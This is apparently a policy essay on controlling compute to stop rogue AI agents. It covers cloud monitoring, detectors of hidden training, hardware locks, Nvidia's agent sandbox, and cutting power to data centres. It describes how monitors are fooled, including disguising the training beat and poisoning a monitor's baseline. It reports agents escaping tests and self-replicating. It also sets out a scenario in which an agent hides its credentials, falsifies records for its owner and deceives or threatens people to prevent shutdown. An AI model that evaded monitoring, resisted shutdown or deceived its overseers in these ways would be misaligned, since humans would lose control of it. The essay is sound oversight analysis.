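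Little of this has become law in the United States. Neither Biden's reporting requirement for large clusters nor the 2024 proposal on foreign customers is in force. The November 2026 rule on remote access doesn't set up the routine comparison of declared and actual workloads that Heim and colleagues proposed.

The European Union imposes a broader reporting requirement, though for environmental reasons. Data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for about 390 H100s, must report their energy use and data traffic. They report totals for the whole site, which don't show what any one customer did.

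### What a provider can see without reading customer data

Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and studied privacy policies to find out what providers already record. The table summarises their findings.

| Information | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, payment card, IP address | Yes | Often |
| Billing records | Type and number of GPUs, hours rented | Yes | Hardly ever |
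| Cluster readings | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, by running the job less efficiently |
| Machine readings | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | Partly, by running the job less efficiently |
| Contents of the job | Code, training data | No | |

Billing records alone set an upper limit on what a customer could have computed:

**maximum FLOP = number of GPUs × operations per second per GPU × seconds rented**

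A server with eight H100s can perform at most about 2 × 10²² 16-bit operations in 30 days. That is about one five-thousandth of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in Biden's order, so the provider can rule out a frontier training run without measuring anything.

A developer could try to stay below a limit by training for a few weeks with one provider, saving the weights and continuing with another. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computing as well as the total. Each provider would then see a customer using tens of thousands of GPUs at once, even though the total it recorded was below the limit.

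Splitting the work among many accounts is harder to detect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises inspectors to assume that all of a cloud provider's customers might be working for one actor. This assumption is more realistic for a fleet of agents spread over separate servers than for a training run, whose machines have to exchange a lot of data.

### How well the signals separate training from inference

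A large training run keeps thousands of GPUs near full power for days or months, while the load from inference varies unpredictably with demand, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). About once a second during training, the chips finish a round of calculation and exchange their adjustments to the weights, and power use drops by roughly 30% until the next round begins. Inference usually lacks this regular pattern because users' requests start and finish at different times.

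In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a power meter outside the operator's control and used a method from sonar to follow the beat in the power draw as it sped up and slowed down. The meter could be simple, since two readings a second were enough.

Other researchers measured real GPUs. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a sensor around the power cable of an H200 and recorded 17 models during training and inference. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia's software provides every second, such as power, temperature and memory in use. They collected these readings on nine types of GPU and tried 20 families of methods for disguising workloads.

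Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current an H200 drew during permitted work, then flagged any readings that looked different. This method needs no examples of forbidden work, so an inspector doesn't have to guess in advance how an operator might cheat.

| Study | Signal | Main result | Against the hardest disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Software readings from the GPU | 98.2% of work classified correctly | 43–87% classified correctly |
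| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in one GPU's cable | 97% classified correctly | 48–88% of training detected |
| Kimpson | Current compared with permitted work | At least 99.9% of training detected in five-second samples | At least 99.9% |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a data centre | At least 96% of training detected in five-minute samples | 27% in five minutes, 87% of runs after a day |

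The studies used different tests, so their percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a provider could reliably detect a large, undisguised training run. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected at least 99.6% of multi-GPU training.

Fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights was much harder to detect when the researchers mixed it with a lot of inference. It produced the lowest scores in the tests by Rahman and Tajdari and in those by Gargiulo and Kulp, although a second test by Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection to at least 98%. This is a serious gap because someone who wanted to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model might train it this way.

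Hiding a large run wastes compute. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp measured reduced the GPU's output by 28 to 69%. In the data centre simulation, the best disguise was to vary the amount of work in each round enough to make the beat hard to follow. When Kimpson and colleagues tried this on a small real model, the model needed 93% more compute to learn as much. A large battery between the meter and the chips could also smooth out the beat, but inspectors could place a second meter between the battery and the chips.

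False alarms may be a bigger practical problem. Heim and colleagues discuss an earlier classifier that was right 95% of the time, and they worried that even a 5% error rate might be too high when a mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Kimpson's monitor did far better, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on a single GPU. At the same rate, though, a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would have more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, far more than inspectors could investigate. This estimate is rough because it is based on one alarm, and a real system might produce fewer by combining readings from many GPUs.

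A cloud provider can trust its own readings when a customer is hiding something. But a provider with something to hide could falsify any reading that passes through its software, so a government would need its own meters. Those can fail too. Kimpson found that adding 90 seconds of training to about half an hour of the recordings used to set the alarm level stopped the monitor from detecting one kind of hidden training, and no alarm showed that anything was wrong.

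A more direct test would check whether the weights in memory are changing, since training changes them and inference doesn't. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that such a test could be developed in under three years.

### Telling a rogue agent from an ordinary customer

None of these four studies tested whether a monitor could detect a rogue agent. A monitor that looks for hidden training would correctly classify an agent's work as inference and not flag it.

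The agent would also need little money for computing. Palisade's paper, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), reports that the open model Qwen3.5-122B runs on two H100s, which cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B needs one A100, at $1 to $2 an hour. A provider that examined only customers with thousands of GPUs would not examine an agent running either model.

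Experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) suggested other signs, including sudden jumps in GPU use, unauthorised hardware and network traffic like that of a swarm of bots. An agent might also repair the security flaw it had used to break in. Sudden jumps are most useful when an agent has hijacked somebody's account, because the provider can compare them with the customer's normal behaviour, which it can't do for a new account.

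Network traffic is probably the best clue that an agent is spreading, since the agent has to contact other machines and copy gigabytes of weights to them. Providers already look for customers who attack other computers, whether or not AI is involved. But an agent that only wrote scam emails would produce little unusual traffic, and many honest customers also move large model files.

Rogue agents are presumably rare, so even an accurate test could produce mostly false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training workloads as training. If a test for rogue agents had the same error rate, a provider with 100,000 GPU customers, ten of them rogue agents, would wrongly flag about 3,000 customers and catch at most ten rogue agents.

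Hugging Face itself caught the agent that broke into its systems in July 2026, largely with its own AI-based defences, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. The company could read its own logs and knew what normal activity looked like. A cloud provider usually knows much less about what its customers' software is supposed to do.

Providers are more useful once a victim has reported an attack, because they can then trace and close the accounts involved. This requires good records but not watching every customer's work.

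### What monitoring could reveal

The privacy objection covers several kinds of secrets, which are exposed by different records. Power and network readings mainly threaten trade secrets. A rival could use them to learn when a company started a large training run, how big it was and how often it failed. Precise readings may reveal more. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2022 study in which researchers worked out a neural network's structure from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. A sensor precise enough to detect disguised training might therefore also reveal details of a model's design, while a slow meter for the whole building would reveal less.

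Medical and legal files are at risk only if somebody looks at the contents of a job, because power readings wouldn't reveal what was in a patient's notes or a client's defence. Heim and colleagues consider it unacceptable to give providers general access to customers' code and data. But without that access, providers can't check which model a customer is running, which would be one of the most useful things to know about a suspected agent.

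Customer records alone are dangerous for journalists and dissidents. A reporter might rent a GPU to search leaked documents without sending them to an AI company. The provider would still have the reporter's name, payment card, location and times of use. A government trying to find the source of the leak could demand those records. Heim and colleagues note that a 2017 Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services, and that the US government used surveillance powers in 2022 to order access to more than 40,000 Microsoft accounts.

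Critics also worry that a government could easily widen a monitoring system once it existed. Heim and colleagues answer that their scheme would cover only a few companies whose computing jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more. That is a good answer as long as the threshold stays high, but a government could lower it by amending the regulation. The American proposal of 2024 already required identity checks on every foreign customer, however small. Heim and colleagues chose not to analyse that broader measure and noted that it had drawn criticism over privacy.

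Rogue agents would give a government a strong reason to lower the threshold. A capable agent can run on two GPUs, so a scheme to find rogue agents would have to monitor students, small companies and journalists who rent that few. The privacy objection is therefore much stronger against monitoring for agents than against monitoring for frontier training.

International monitoring would also face legal trouble. The European Court of Justice has struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States because they didn't protect Europeans' privacy well enough. A US requirement that cloud providers report on European customers could fail for the same reason.

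### Proving that a job followed the rules

Confidential computing could allow some checks without exposing the work. The processor encrypts the job's code and data so that the provider's staff and software can't read them. It also calculates a digital fingerprint of the loaded code and signs that fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. A regulator compares the fingerprint with that of an approved program. If they match, the regulator knows which program ran without seeing the data.

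To verify a limit on training, the approved program could count its operations and report only whether the total stayed below 10²⁴. A hospital could use the same method to prove that it was running an approved model without revealing anything about its patients.

The H100 and many server processors from Intel and AMD have these features, and cloud companies already sell access to them. Their use in regulation is less developed. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had fully tested such checks in commercial data centres. One method for verifying training data still required the developer to show sensitive data to the inspector.

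The protection also depends on the chip keeping its key secret from the data centre's owner. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract such keys from servers with Intel and AMD processors. The attack requires physical access to the server, which the data centre's owner has.

Confidential computing would hide a rogue agent's workload from the cloud provider just as it would hide a hospital's. Nvidia turns off a GPU's detailed performance counters in this mode because they could leak information about the job. The provider would still have billing records, power use and network traffic, but it would have less information than it would without confidential computing.

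The July 2025 Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes special-purpose hardware as well as a data centre that two rival governments would both inspect. The governments could run tests on secret material there and release only the results. The design is meant to work even if developers can train models efficiently across many small sites and armies use AI for secret work.

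None of this was ready in 2025. The report predicts that rules for data centres will be verifiable after five years of serious effort, but gives only a "maybe" for a system to detect and respond to AI emergencies. An escaped agent may be more like such an emergency than like a violation of a training limit.

These designs can confirm compliance only with rules that a computer can test. A computer can count operations or check whether a model is on an approved list, but it can't easily test whether somebody still controls an agent. A workable substitute might require a named person to approve each job and renew the approval every week. An agent abandoned by its owner would then stop within a week, though one that had stolen the owner's credentials or found a willing helper could keep running.

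### Who decides who gets computing power

A rule that confined large models to approved data centres would give more power to the companies that own those centres. Three American companies received 61% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Amazon had 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, and no other company had more than 4%. The market had doubled to $168 billion in two years, but the top three's combined share was only one percentage point lower than a year earlier.

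These figures cover all kinds of cloud computing. Ownership of AI hardware is similarly concentrated, as Epoch AI's estimates show.

Today, a company that Amazon turns away can buy its own servers. Under a strict limit on GPU concentration, it would have to find another approved provider, and there might be fewer to choose from. If meeting the rules cost each provider $5 million a year, a small provider with $100 million in annual sales would spend 5% of its revenue on compliance, while Amazon would spend about 0.003% of its roughly $184 billion in annual cloud sales.

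The AI Now Institute's argument that concentrated computing power entrenches the dominant firms is especially strong when those firms also make AI models. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic gets most of its compute from Google and Amazon, which both develop competing models. Under the duties Heim and colleagues propose, a provider would check the declarations of a competitor and could suspend that competitor's work. The competitor would have to plan for misuse of this power even if it never happened.

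Heim and colleagues expect their scheme to have little effect on competition, because it covers only very large providers and customers. Their reasoning seems reasonable for reports on frontier training, but it doesn't apply to a rule that moves nearly every large model into approved data centres.

New cloud companies might weaken the three leaders. CoreWeave, Anthropic and SpaceX, which bought the AI company xAI this year, now each have 2 or 3% of the market. But Anthropic and SpaceX also develop frontier models, so their customers could face the same conflict of interest.

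Supporters of limits can reply that governments could provide computing power themselves. Britain's Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GPUs that are roughly comparable to H100s. It is useful for researchers but amounts to less than 0.03% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. A public supply equal to 1% of that total would require 200,000 H100s. At $30,000 each, they would cost about $6 billion, not including buildings or electricity.

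Who owns the public hardware matters too. The pilot of the American government's National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing, has relied partly on contributions from companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. It lowers researchers' costs but doesn't make them independent of those companies. A government-owned data centre would end that dependence for start-ups, but dissidents might trust the government less than they trust a company like Amazon.

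Governments could instead require approved data centres to serve every lawful customer on equal terms, much as many countries require of telephone companies. A customer who was refused could appeal to a court. This would cost far less than building public data centres and would protect customers against arbitrary refusals by companies, but it wouldn't help people whose work the government had made illegal.

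### A single point of failure

If most AI ran in a few data centres, one fault could also affect many people at once. A large data centre probably fails less often than a server in an office, because it has backup power and specialist staff. But on October 20, 2025, a fault in Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted apps, banks and other services around the world for much of the day. Someone running a model on a local server could have carried on working.

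Approved data centres would hold the weights of the most valuable models, and Heim and colleagues doubt that providers' normal defences would stop government-backed hackers. A monitoring system would add new targets, including records of every large customer's work and the controls for suspending accounts. An intruder could use those controls to shut out the people trying to stop the attack.

Cloud providers may also cause failures by relying too much on their own AI agents. A software engineer interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* linked recent cloud outages to developers who had given agents too much freedom and checked the agents' work less and less. The engineer expected more cases in which AI did something harmful and "humans allowed them to do that because they got lazy".

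Governments could reduce these risks by requiring essential services to use at least two unconnected providers, or by letting them keep some of their own hardware. MIRI's treaty would allow a local backup server, while Plan A would limit the backup to ordinary computers.

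## Turning off GPUs already in use, by hardware locks or power cuts

A register shows the authorities where GPUs are, but it doesn't stop an agent already running on them. Two ways to stop one are to build a lock into each chip, so that a regulator can disable or slow the chip remotely, and to cut off the electricity. Most of the locks exist only as designs, and cutting the power is much harder than it sounds, at least in the United States.

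### Licences that run out

The most detailed design for an off-switch works like a prepaid electricity meter. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 proposed controls, describes a version by a researcher named Petrie. The manufacturer spreads thousands of small security blocks over the chip, and each one controls a piece of circuitry that the chip can't work without. The licence then works in four steps:

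1. A block generates a random number, which goes to the regulator.
2. The regulator writes a licence containing that number and signs it with a secret key.
3. The block checks the signature against a matching public key, which the manufacturer has wired permanently into the chip. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its usage allowance.
4. The allowance falls as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the block stops its piece of circuitry and the chip becomes useless.

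The random number keeps an owner from reusing an old licence. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Ansari doubts that such small blocks have enough room for protection against known attacks, such as briefly disturbing the chip's voltage so that a false licence passes the check.

A rival design puts the AI chip in a sealed case with a single guard processor. If someone breaks the seal, fuses blow and permanently disable the chip. One sealed case is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but a single flaw in the guard processor would defeat the lock. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would also have to pass through that processor, and nobody has published how much this would slow the chip.

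A rogue agent can't open a case or solder a wire without a human helper, so locks like these should resist it better than they resist a determined government. But the agent may not need to break the lock, because the licence belongs to the chip's owner. If an agent broke into a hospital's server, the regulator would keep renewing the hospital's licence until somebody discovered the intrusion. With weekly licences, the agent could then run for up to seven more days, enough for about 200 consecutive jumps at the 50 minutes per jump that Palisade measured. Hourly licences would stop it much sooner, but a broken internet connection would then shut down the hospital's own work within an hour. The "continue" messages in Plan A would involve the same trade-off.

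A gentler scheme, which Ansari takes from the research organisation RAND, would let an unlicensed GPU run at 1% of its computing performance. Intel already sells a similar service that activates extra features in a processor after the customer pays for them.

Cutting a chip to 1% of its speed can be much less effective than switching it off, depending on which part slows down. To produce a token, a model performs about two operations for each parameter it uses. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash uses 16 billion parameters at a time, so it needs about 32 billion operations per token. Eight H100s at 1% of their arithmetic speed still perform 79 trillion operations a second, enough in theory for about 2,500 tokens a second. That is close to the earlier estimate of about 2,900 for a full-speed server running a trillion-parameter model, where memory speed sets the limit. A licence that restricted only arithmetic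 would therefore make training a hundred times slower but might barely affect a group of agents.

### Limits on connections

To limit connections, the manufacturer or regulator would give each chip a list of the others in its group, and the chip would slow its exchanges with any chip not on the list. Ansari describes a proposal that came out of a request for comments by the Bureau of Industry and Security and would limit these exchanges to less than 1 gigabyte a second, compared with 900 gigabytes a second between H100s in the same server.

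No chip enforces such a limit today. Ansari found no published calculation of the right speed for the limit, and better methods of distributed training keep reducing the speed a training run needs.

The limit would do even less against agents, because chips that each hold a block of a model's layers exchange very little data. At 1 gigabyte a second, sending the 30 kilobytes needed for one token takes 0.03 milliseconds. Chips that had never been authorised to work together could run a large model this way with hardly any delay.

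### Reports of use and location

An H100 already tracks its operations, memory accesses and power draw. For a regulator to trust these figures, the chip would need to sign its totals with a key that the owner can't copy and send them at regular intervals. The current counters aren't secure enough for this, because Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and software can reach them through the chip's firmware. Even accurate totals wouldn't distinguish a month of inference for a hospital from a month of inference for a rogue agent.

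Checking a chip's location is closer to practical. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the signed answer. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow down its location. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would be enough for the whole system and cost under $1 million over several years.

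Locating chips by signal delay would suit a rule about concentration better than most of the other controls, since it could reveal that a chip had left the country where its owner registered it. But it could not distinguish a data centre from a garage in the same city, because one millisecond of unexplained delay can change the estimated distance by up to 150 kilometres.

### Lists of approved models

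In August 2026 a forum post, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, proposed that GPUs should load only models with a safety certificate. The idea came from the web, where certificate authorities vouch for sites that encrypt their visitors' data. For AI, an authority would approve a model and could then sign a digital fingerprint of its weights. CUDA, the software that runs programs on Nvidia's GPUs, would check for a valid certificate when someone tried to load a model and block the model from loading if it found none.

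A little extra training would get a model past the blacklist proposed in 2023, but the altered model would not be on a list of approved models. Someone who trained the safeguards out of an open-weight model therefore could not run the result on a GPU that enforced the approved list.

The list would also reject harmless changes, including ones researchers and hobbyists make every day. The author would therefore apply it only to very capable models, such as those at or above ASL-3, a level at which Anthropic adds stronger safeguards against misuse. But a GPU can't measure how capable a model is before running it, because a model is only a large set of numbers. An owner could label a strong model as a weak one, or load the weights as if they were data for a weather simulation. To prevent that, the authority would have to approve every program that uses the GPU. A commenter pointed out that Apple's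 chips already work roughly like this, since they run only software Apple has signed. Apple's customers accept that on a phone, but it would be a drastic change for people who write their own programs.

An agent that used an approved model would pass the check. If the authority had approved GLM-5.2, the list wouldn't have stopped the worm in Anthropic's experiment. The author concedes that nobody knows how to reliably establish that a model is safe, and that Nvidia has little reason to limit what its customers can run. The author sees these as bigger obstacles than the engineering, and has already built a detailed demonstration on AMD's secure processors.

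### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

Officials will hesitate to use all-or-nothing switches when they aren't sure. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026), Princeton University engineers Ma and Forzani propose a control that slows an AI by degrees, which they argue gives people time to investigate. The AI would have to work more slowly or switch to a weaker model, and either would reduce the danger.

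They looked for parts of a GPU where a small change would cause a large slowdown, and chose four controls in the on-chip memory, which holds data close to the processing cores. A model first reads the prompt, many tokens at once, and then writes the answer one token at a time. Reading depends on reusing data in a shared store called the L2 cache, while writing depends more on how quickly each piece of data arrives.

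The two phases therefore respond to different controls. On a simulated A100, cutting the L2 cache to an eighth of its size made reading up to 80% slower but hardly affected writing. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly reduced writing speed by 80% but hardly affected reading. The changes took effect within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a ten-thousandth of a second, and needed very little extra circuitry.

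Unlike a limit on arithmetic, these controls affect what agents depend on. If an H100 responded in the same way, each of the 70 agents on a server would drop from 42 tokens a second to about eight, which is still about six English words a second. An agent could make up the loss by spreading to five times as many chips, if it could find some that weren't slowed.

The design would slow certain kinds of calculation whatever their purpose, so a hospital's model on the same chip would slow down as much as the agent. Ma and Forzani leave open what would trigger the slowdown. One possibility is a detector on the chip that recognises dangerous behaviour, which would require a much better understanding of how models work internally. The other is a signed message from a trusted authority, which would first have to learn about the agent in some other way.

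### Which of these controls exist

Ansari rated the proposals' readiness on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" controls have working systems or prototypes, and "near-term" ones need engineering but no basic research. Controls that require research are plausible but have no working prototype, and speculative ones lack a clear plan.

| Control | Ansari's rating | Effect on an agent that is already running |
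|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider suspends an account | Currently deployable | Stops it, once somebody has reported it |
| Location check by software | Near-term | None |
| Usage reports from the chip | Requires research | None, though they might help investigators |
| Expiring licences and off-switches | Requires research | Stops it when the current licence runs out |
| Proof of which program is running | Requires research | Could stop it, if its model isn't approved |
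| Connection limits in the chip | Speculative | Very little |

Suspending an account is the only control in the table that could stop an agent today. It needs no special hardware, but it doesn't work on chips that people own themselves. The Princeton controls aren't in the table because they came out three months after Ansari's review. So far they exist only in simulation.

### Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform

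Nvidia sells hardware that lets a computer's owner, but not a regulator, cut off an agent within milliseconds. The company launched its Open Agent Safety Platform on September 28, 2026, after several AI companies reported that agents had escaped from test environments. Nvidia (2026) compares the platform to the web browser, which made the internet safer by isolating each page instead of trusting the people who wrote it. More than 100 organisations backed the launch, according to *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform With 100 Industry Partners* (Abinaya, 2026).

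The platform has two layers. The software layer, called OpenShell, runs each agent in a sandbox on an ordinary processor. The agent can't reach anything by default, and a supervisor program outside the sandbox checks all of the agent's network requests. The supervisor can let the agent read from a database while blocking changes to it. It also keeps the real passwords, so the agent never holds them.

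The hardware layer, called Sentry, runs on BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles a server's network traffic. An agent consists of a program that takes actions and a model that selects them, and the program has to keep querying the model. Sentry sits on the only path between the two. In a later technical article, Nvidia (2026) explains that Sentry decrypts the messages and checks them against the owner's rules. It also inspects the memory in which the agent's program runs for signs of tampering. If it finds a problem, Sentry can cut the agent off from its model. Software on the main processor can't switch Sentry off, even if the agent has taken over that processor.

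The organisation that runs the agents, not Nvidia or a government, sets their limits and decides when to quarantine them. Nvidia's product page, *OpenShell*, describes limits that the operator defines. The system can immediately quarantine an agent that exceeds them, according to *Nvidia introduces new safety platform for autonomous AI agents* (Kitson, 2026).

This could help with agents that start inside a company's own data centre, which are the most capable ones. If OpenAI or Anthropic ran its tests this way, an agent would have to get past a second processor as well as the sandbox. The protection ends if the agent copies its weights to another machine, because the copy's path to its model would be unguarded. A criminal who wants an agent to misbehave wouldn't install the platform.

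Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also working toward "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", using an AI monitor that reads its agents' reasoning. Automatic systems can react in seconds, before an agent has copied itself, but they will stop some harmless agents by mistake. A company can accept that risk for its own work more easily than a regulator can for everyone's.

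### The objection that no lock can pick out the dangerous uses

The main objection to regulators' locks is that there is probably no technical method that would block only the excessively risky uses of AI chips and leave nearly all other users their privacy and freedom. It comes from a specialist in AI workloads who played a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls. The specialist spent months looking for such a method without finding one, and concluded that there is no real precedent for one in the history of computing.

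The argument depends on a comparison with uranium, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had used to argue for tracking chips. Apart from bombs, uranium is mainly used to make electricity, so inspectors can monitor the power stations without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips are themselves general-purpose, like electricity, and have no equivalent of the power station that a government could monitor instead. To control what the chips do, it has to monitor the people and companies that use them.

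The specialist still supports some export controls and identity checks, but worries that strict control of chips might prevent one catastrophe while making another more likely. It would give great power to whoever ran it and might help a government make its rule permanent.

The objection holds for the mechanisms above, because none of them can detect whether someone has lost control of an agent. A regulator can work around this by restricting everyone, for example by limiting the speed of communication between chips, or by learning much more about each user. Nvidia's platform avoids the problem because owners already have the right to monitor their own machines, but it works only if they want to use it.

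The objection is weaker against a limit on training, which a chip could verify by counting operations without revealing much else. Counting isn't enough to enforce a limit on dangerous agents, because a dangerous agent and a customer-service agent can perform the same number of operations.

### The chips already sold

Most of these locks have to be built into the chip at the factory. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, the chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035.

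A simple calculation shows why four years might be about right. Suppose that from some date every new chip has a lock and that no old chip ever wears out. Then

**share of computing power without locks = 1 ÷ (yearly growth factor)^(years since that date)**

The table compares the recent growth rate of about 3.3-fold a year with a slower one.

| Years since the first locked chips | Share without locks, if the total grows 3.3-fold a year | Share without locks, if the total doubles each year |
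|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50% |
| 2 | 9% | 25% |
| 3 | 3% | 13% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 6% |

A falling share of unlocked chips helps a limit on frontier training, because a secret project with only old chips would fall further behind every year. For agents, the number of unlocked chips matters more than their share, and adding new locked chips doesn't reduce that number. If the total grew 3.3-fold a year, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would become about 400 million by the middle of 2028, the earliest date for the first locked chips. If owners then scrapped a fifth of the remaining unlocked chips each year, over 40 million would be left ten years later, twice the number at the end of 2025.

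Both rates are guesses, and growth may well slow. But each year of delay adds more unlocked chips than all previous years combined. Ansari adds that the opportunity to require locks may not last, because governments can only do so while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, and China is investing heavily in making its own.

Manufacturers could add some functions to existing chips with a software update, since the H100 already has a built-in secret key. But owners could refuse the update to avoid the lock. The quick failure of Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining also suggests software locks don't last long on machines people have at home.

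Limits on concentration would help with old chips in a way that better locks can't. An old chip in a registered data centre has less need of a lock, because its owner can unplug it. The problem is old chips outside registered data centres, which a government could offer to buy back. A million H100s would cost $10 billion at $10,000 each, which is a guess at the second-hand price.

### What a power cut is for

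Cutting an AI's power works whatever software is running. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a study published on October 28 by Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concludes that if an AI escaped its operator's control tomorrow, neither US federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its power fast enough.

They treat the power cut as the last of six steps, because it is the least precise and the most costly.

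| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or the company using the AI | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it or cancel its passwords | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's hardware |
| Shut down the building | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
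| Force a disconnection from the internet | Network companies | Many companies have to act, and one missed connection is enough |
| Cut the grid connection | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI is running abroad |

Officials would need the last step only if the others had failed. The developer might be unable to act, or might refuse to for commercial reasons. The AI might have turned the company's monitoring against it, or people might not agree in time that they had lost control. Colgan and colleagues point out that these failures aren't independent. A capable AI could cause all of them by deceiving or threatening the people who would otherwise order a shutdown.

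Colgan and colleagues chose a main scenario of moderate severity, because officials might simply ignore the law in a disaster that threatened the whole country, and a minor incident wouldn't justify cutting anyone's power. They imagine a moderately capable agent on hardware that investigators can identify. A medium-sized company has licensed a closed frontier model, trained it further for commercial hacking work and installed it in a colocation data centre, a building where several companies rent space for their machines. The licence gives the model's developer no control over the resulting agent.

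Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates new passwords for itself under its owner's name, so no complete list of them exists, and extracts payments that look like consulting fees. It gives its owner false records, and the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

The scenario is plausible because each part resembles something agents have already done in tests, including obtaining passwords that their operators didn't know about. It also makes a power cut more likely to work by assuming that the agent can't quickly set itself up somewhere else. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that some agents can, and that cutting the power probably won't work against an agent that moves faster than an official order.

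### Why the order would probably come too late

If the companies involved won't act, the realistic way to stop the agent is through a court. Colgan and colleagues identify five failure modes for a shutdown order, including the difficulty of finding the hardware, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainties. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that grid rules make no provision for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away. A court might eventually order a disconnection, but the agent could copy itself elsewhere while the judge considered the case.

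The delays add up:

**time until the chips stop = time to notice + time to find them + time to get an order + time on backup power**

Suppose investigators need one day to find the data centre after somebody notices the problem, a court takes two days, and the generators have fuel for another two. The agent then has five days, in which it could make 144 jumps in a row at the speed of the agents in Palisade's tests. It could also move a large model, since the 500 gigabytes of a trillion-parameter model take less than seven minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. Officials would therefore have to cut the internet connection before the power, and cutting the connection involves more companies than any other step.

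Backup power is a serious obstacle to shutting down GPUs by cutting electricity, because data centres are built to survive the loss of the grid. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after their grid connection failed. Disconnecting a data centre can also disturb other customers' electricity supply, because a grid has to keep supply and demand in balance. Owens (2026), in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*, describes how more than 3 gigawatts of data centre demand disappeared within seconds in Virginia in 2026. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, compares this with a 2024 event and expects that data centres will soon be required to stay connected through short disturbances.

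The federal government has emergency powers over electricity, but it has used them to keep power flowing. In May 2025 the Energy Department ordered a Michigan utility not to close an old power plant, according to *The President and the Power Grid*. More recent orders have affected data centres directly. During a heatwave in July 2026, the department told data centres on the East Coast to use their own generators so that homes could run air conditioning, according to Hale (2026), *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*. An October order allowed a distributor to move large customers to backup power if necessary, according to Combs (2026), *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*. Officials can use such orders to take a data centre off the grid quickly when electricity is short, but its chips keep running on backup power.

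According to the German broadcaster DW, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would require an AI company to shut down a rogue agent by disabling or slowing technical processes, but wouldn't create a physical switch. Ted Lieu, one of the bill's sponsors, calls the summer's escapes from OpenAI and Anthropic "warning shots" in *AI models are escaping their cages*, an article on his website. The bill's requirement would help if the company still controlled the agent. It would help less in the Brown scenario, where the developer can't reach the agent and its owner doesn't know anything is wrong. Colgan and colleagues find the same gap in current proposals generally, which focus on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to carry out that decision.

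Opponents of the bill think the switch would itself be dangerous, as the Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues. As with off-switches in the chip, the danger is greatest if an intruder can trigger the switch remotely at many data centres at once. A breaker that somebody has to pull by hand is slower but can't be hacked from another country.

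### Concentrated and scattered chips

A power cut works best when all the chips are in one place. The fraud network imagined earlier, with 17,000 H100s, would fill 2,125 servers and draw about 22 megawatts, not counting cooling. If the servers were all in one building, investigators could find it from its electricity use, one judge could order the shutdown, and one operator could cut the internet connection, the grid supply and the generators together.

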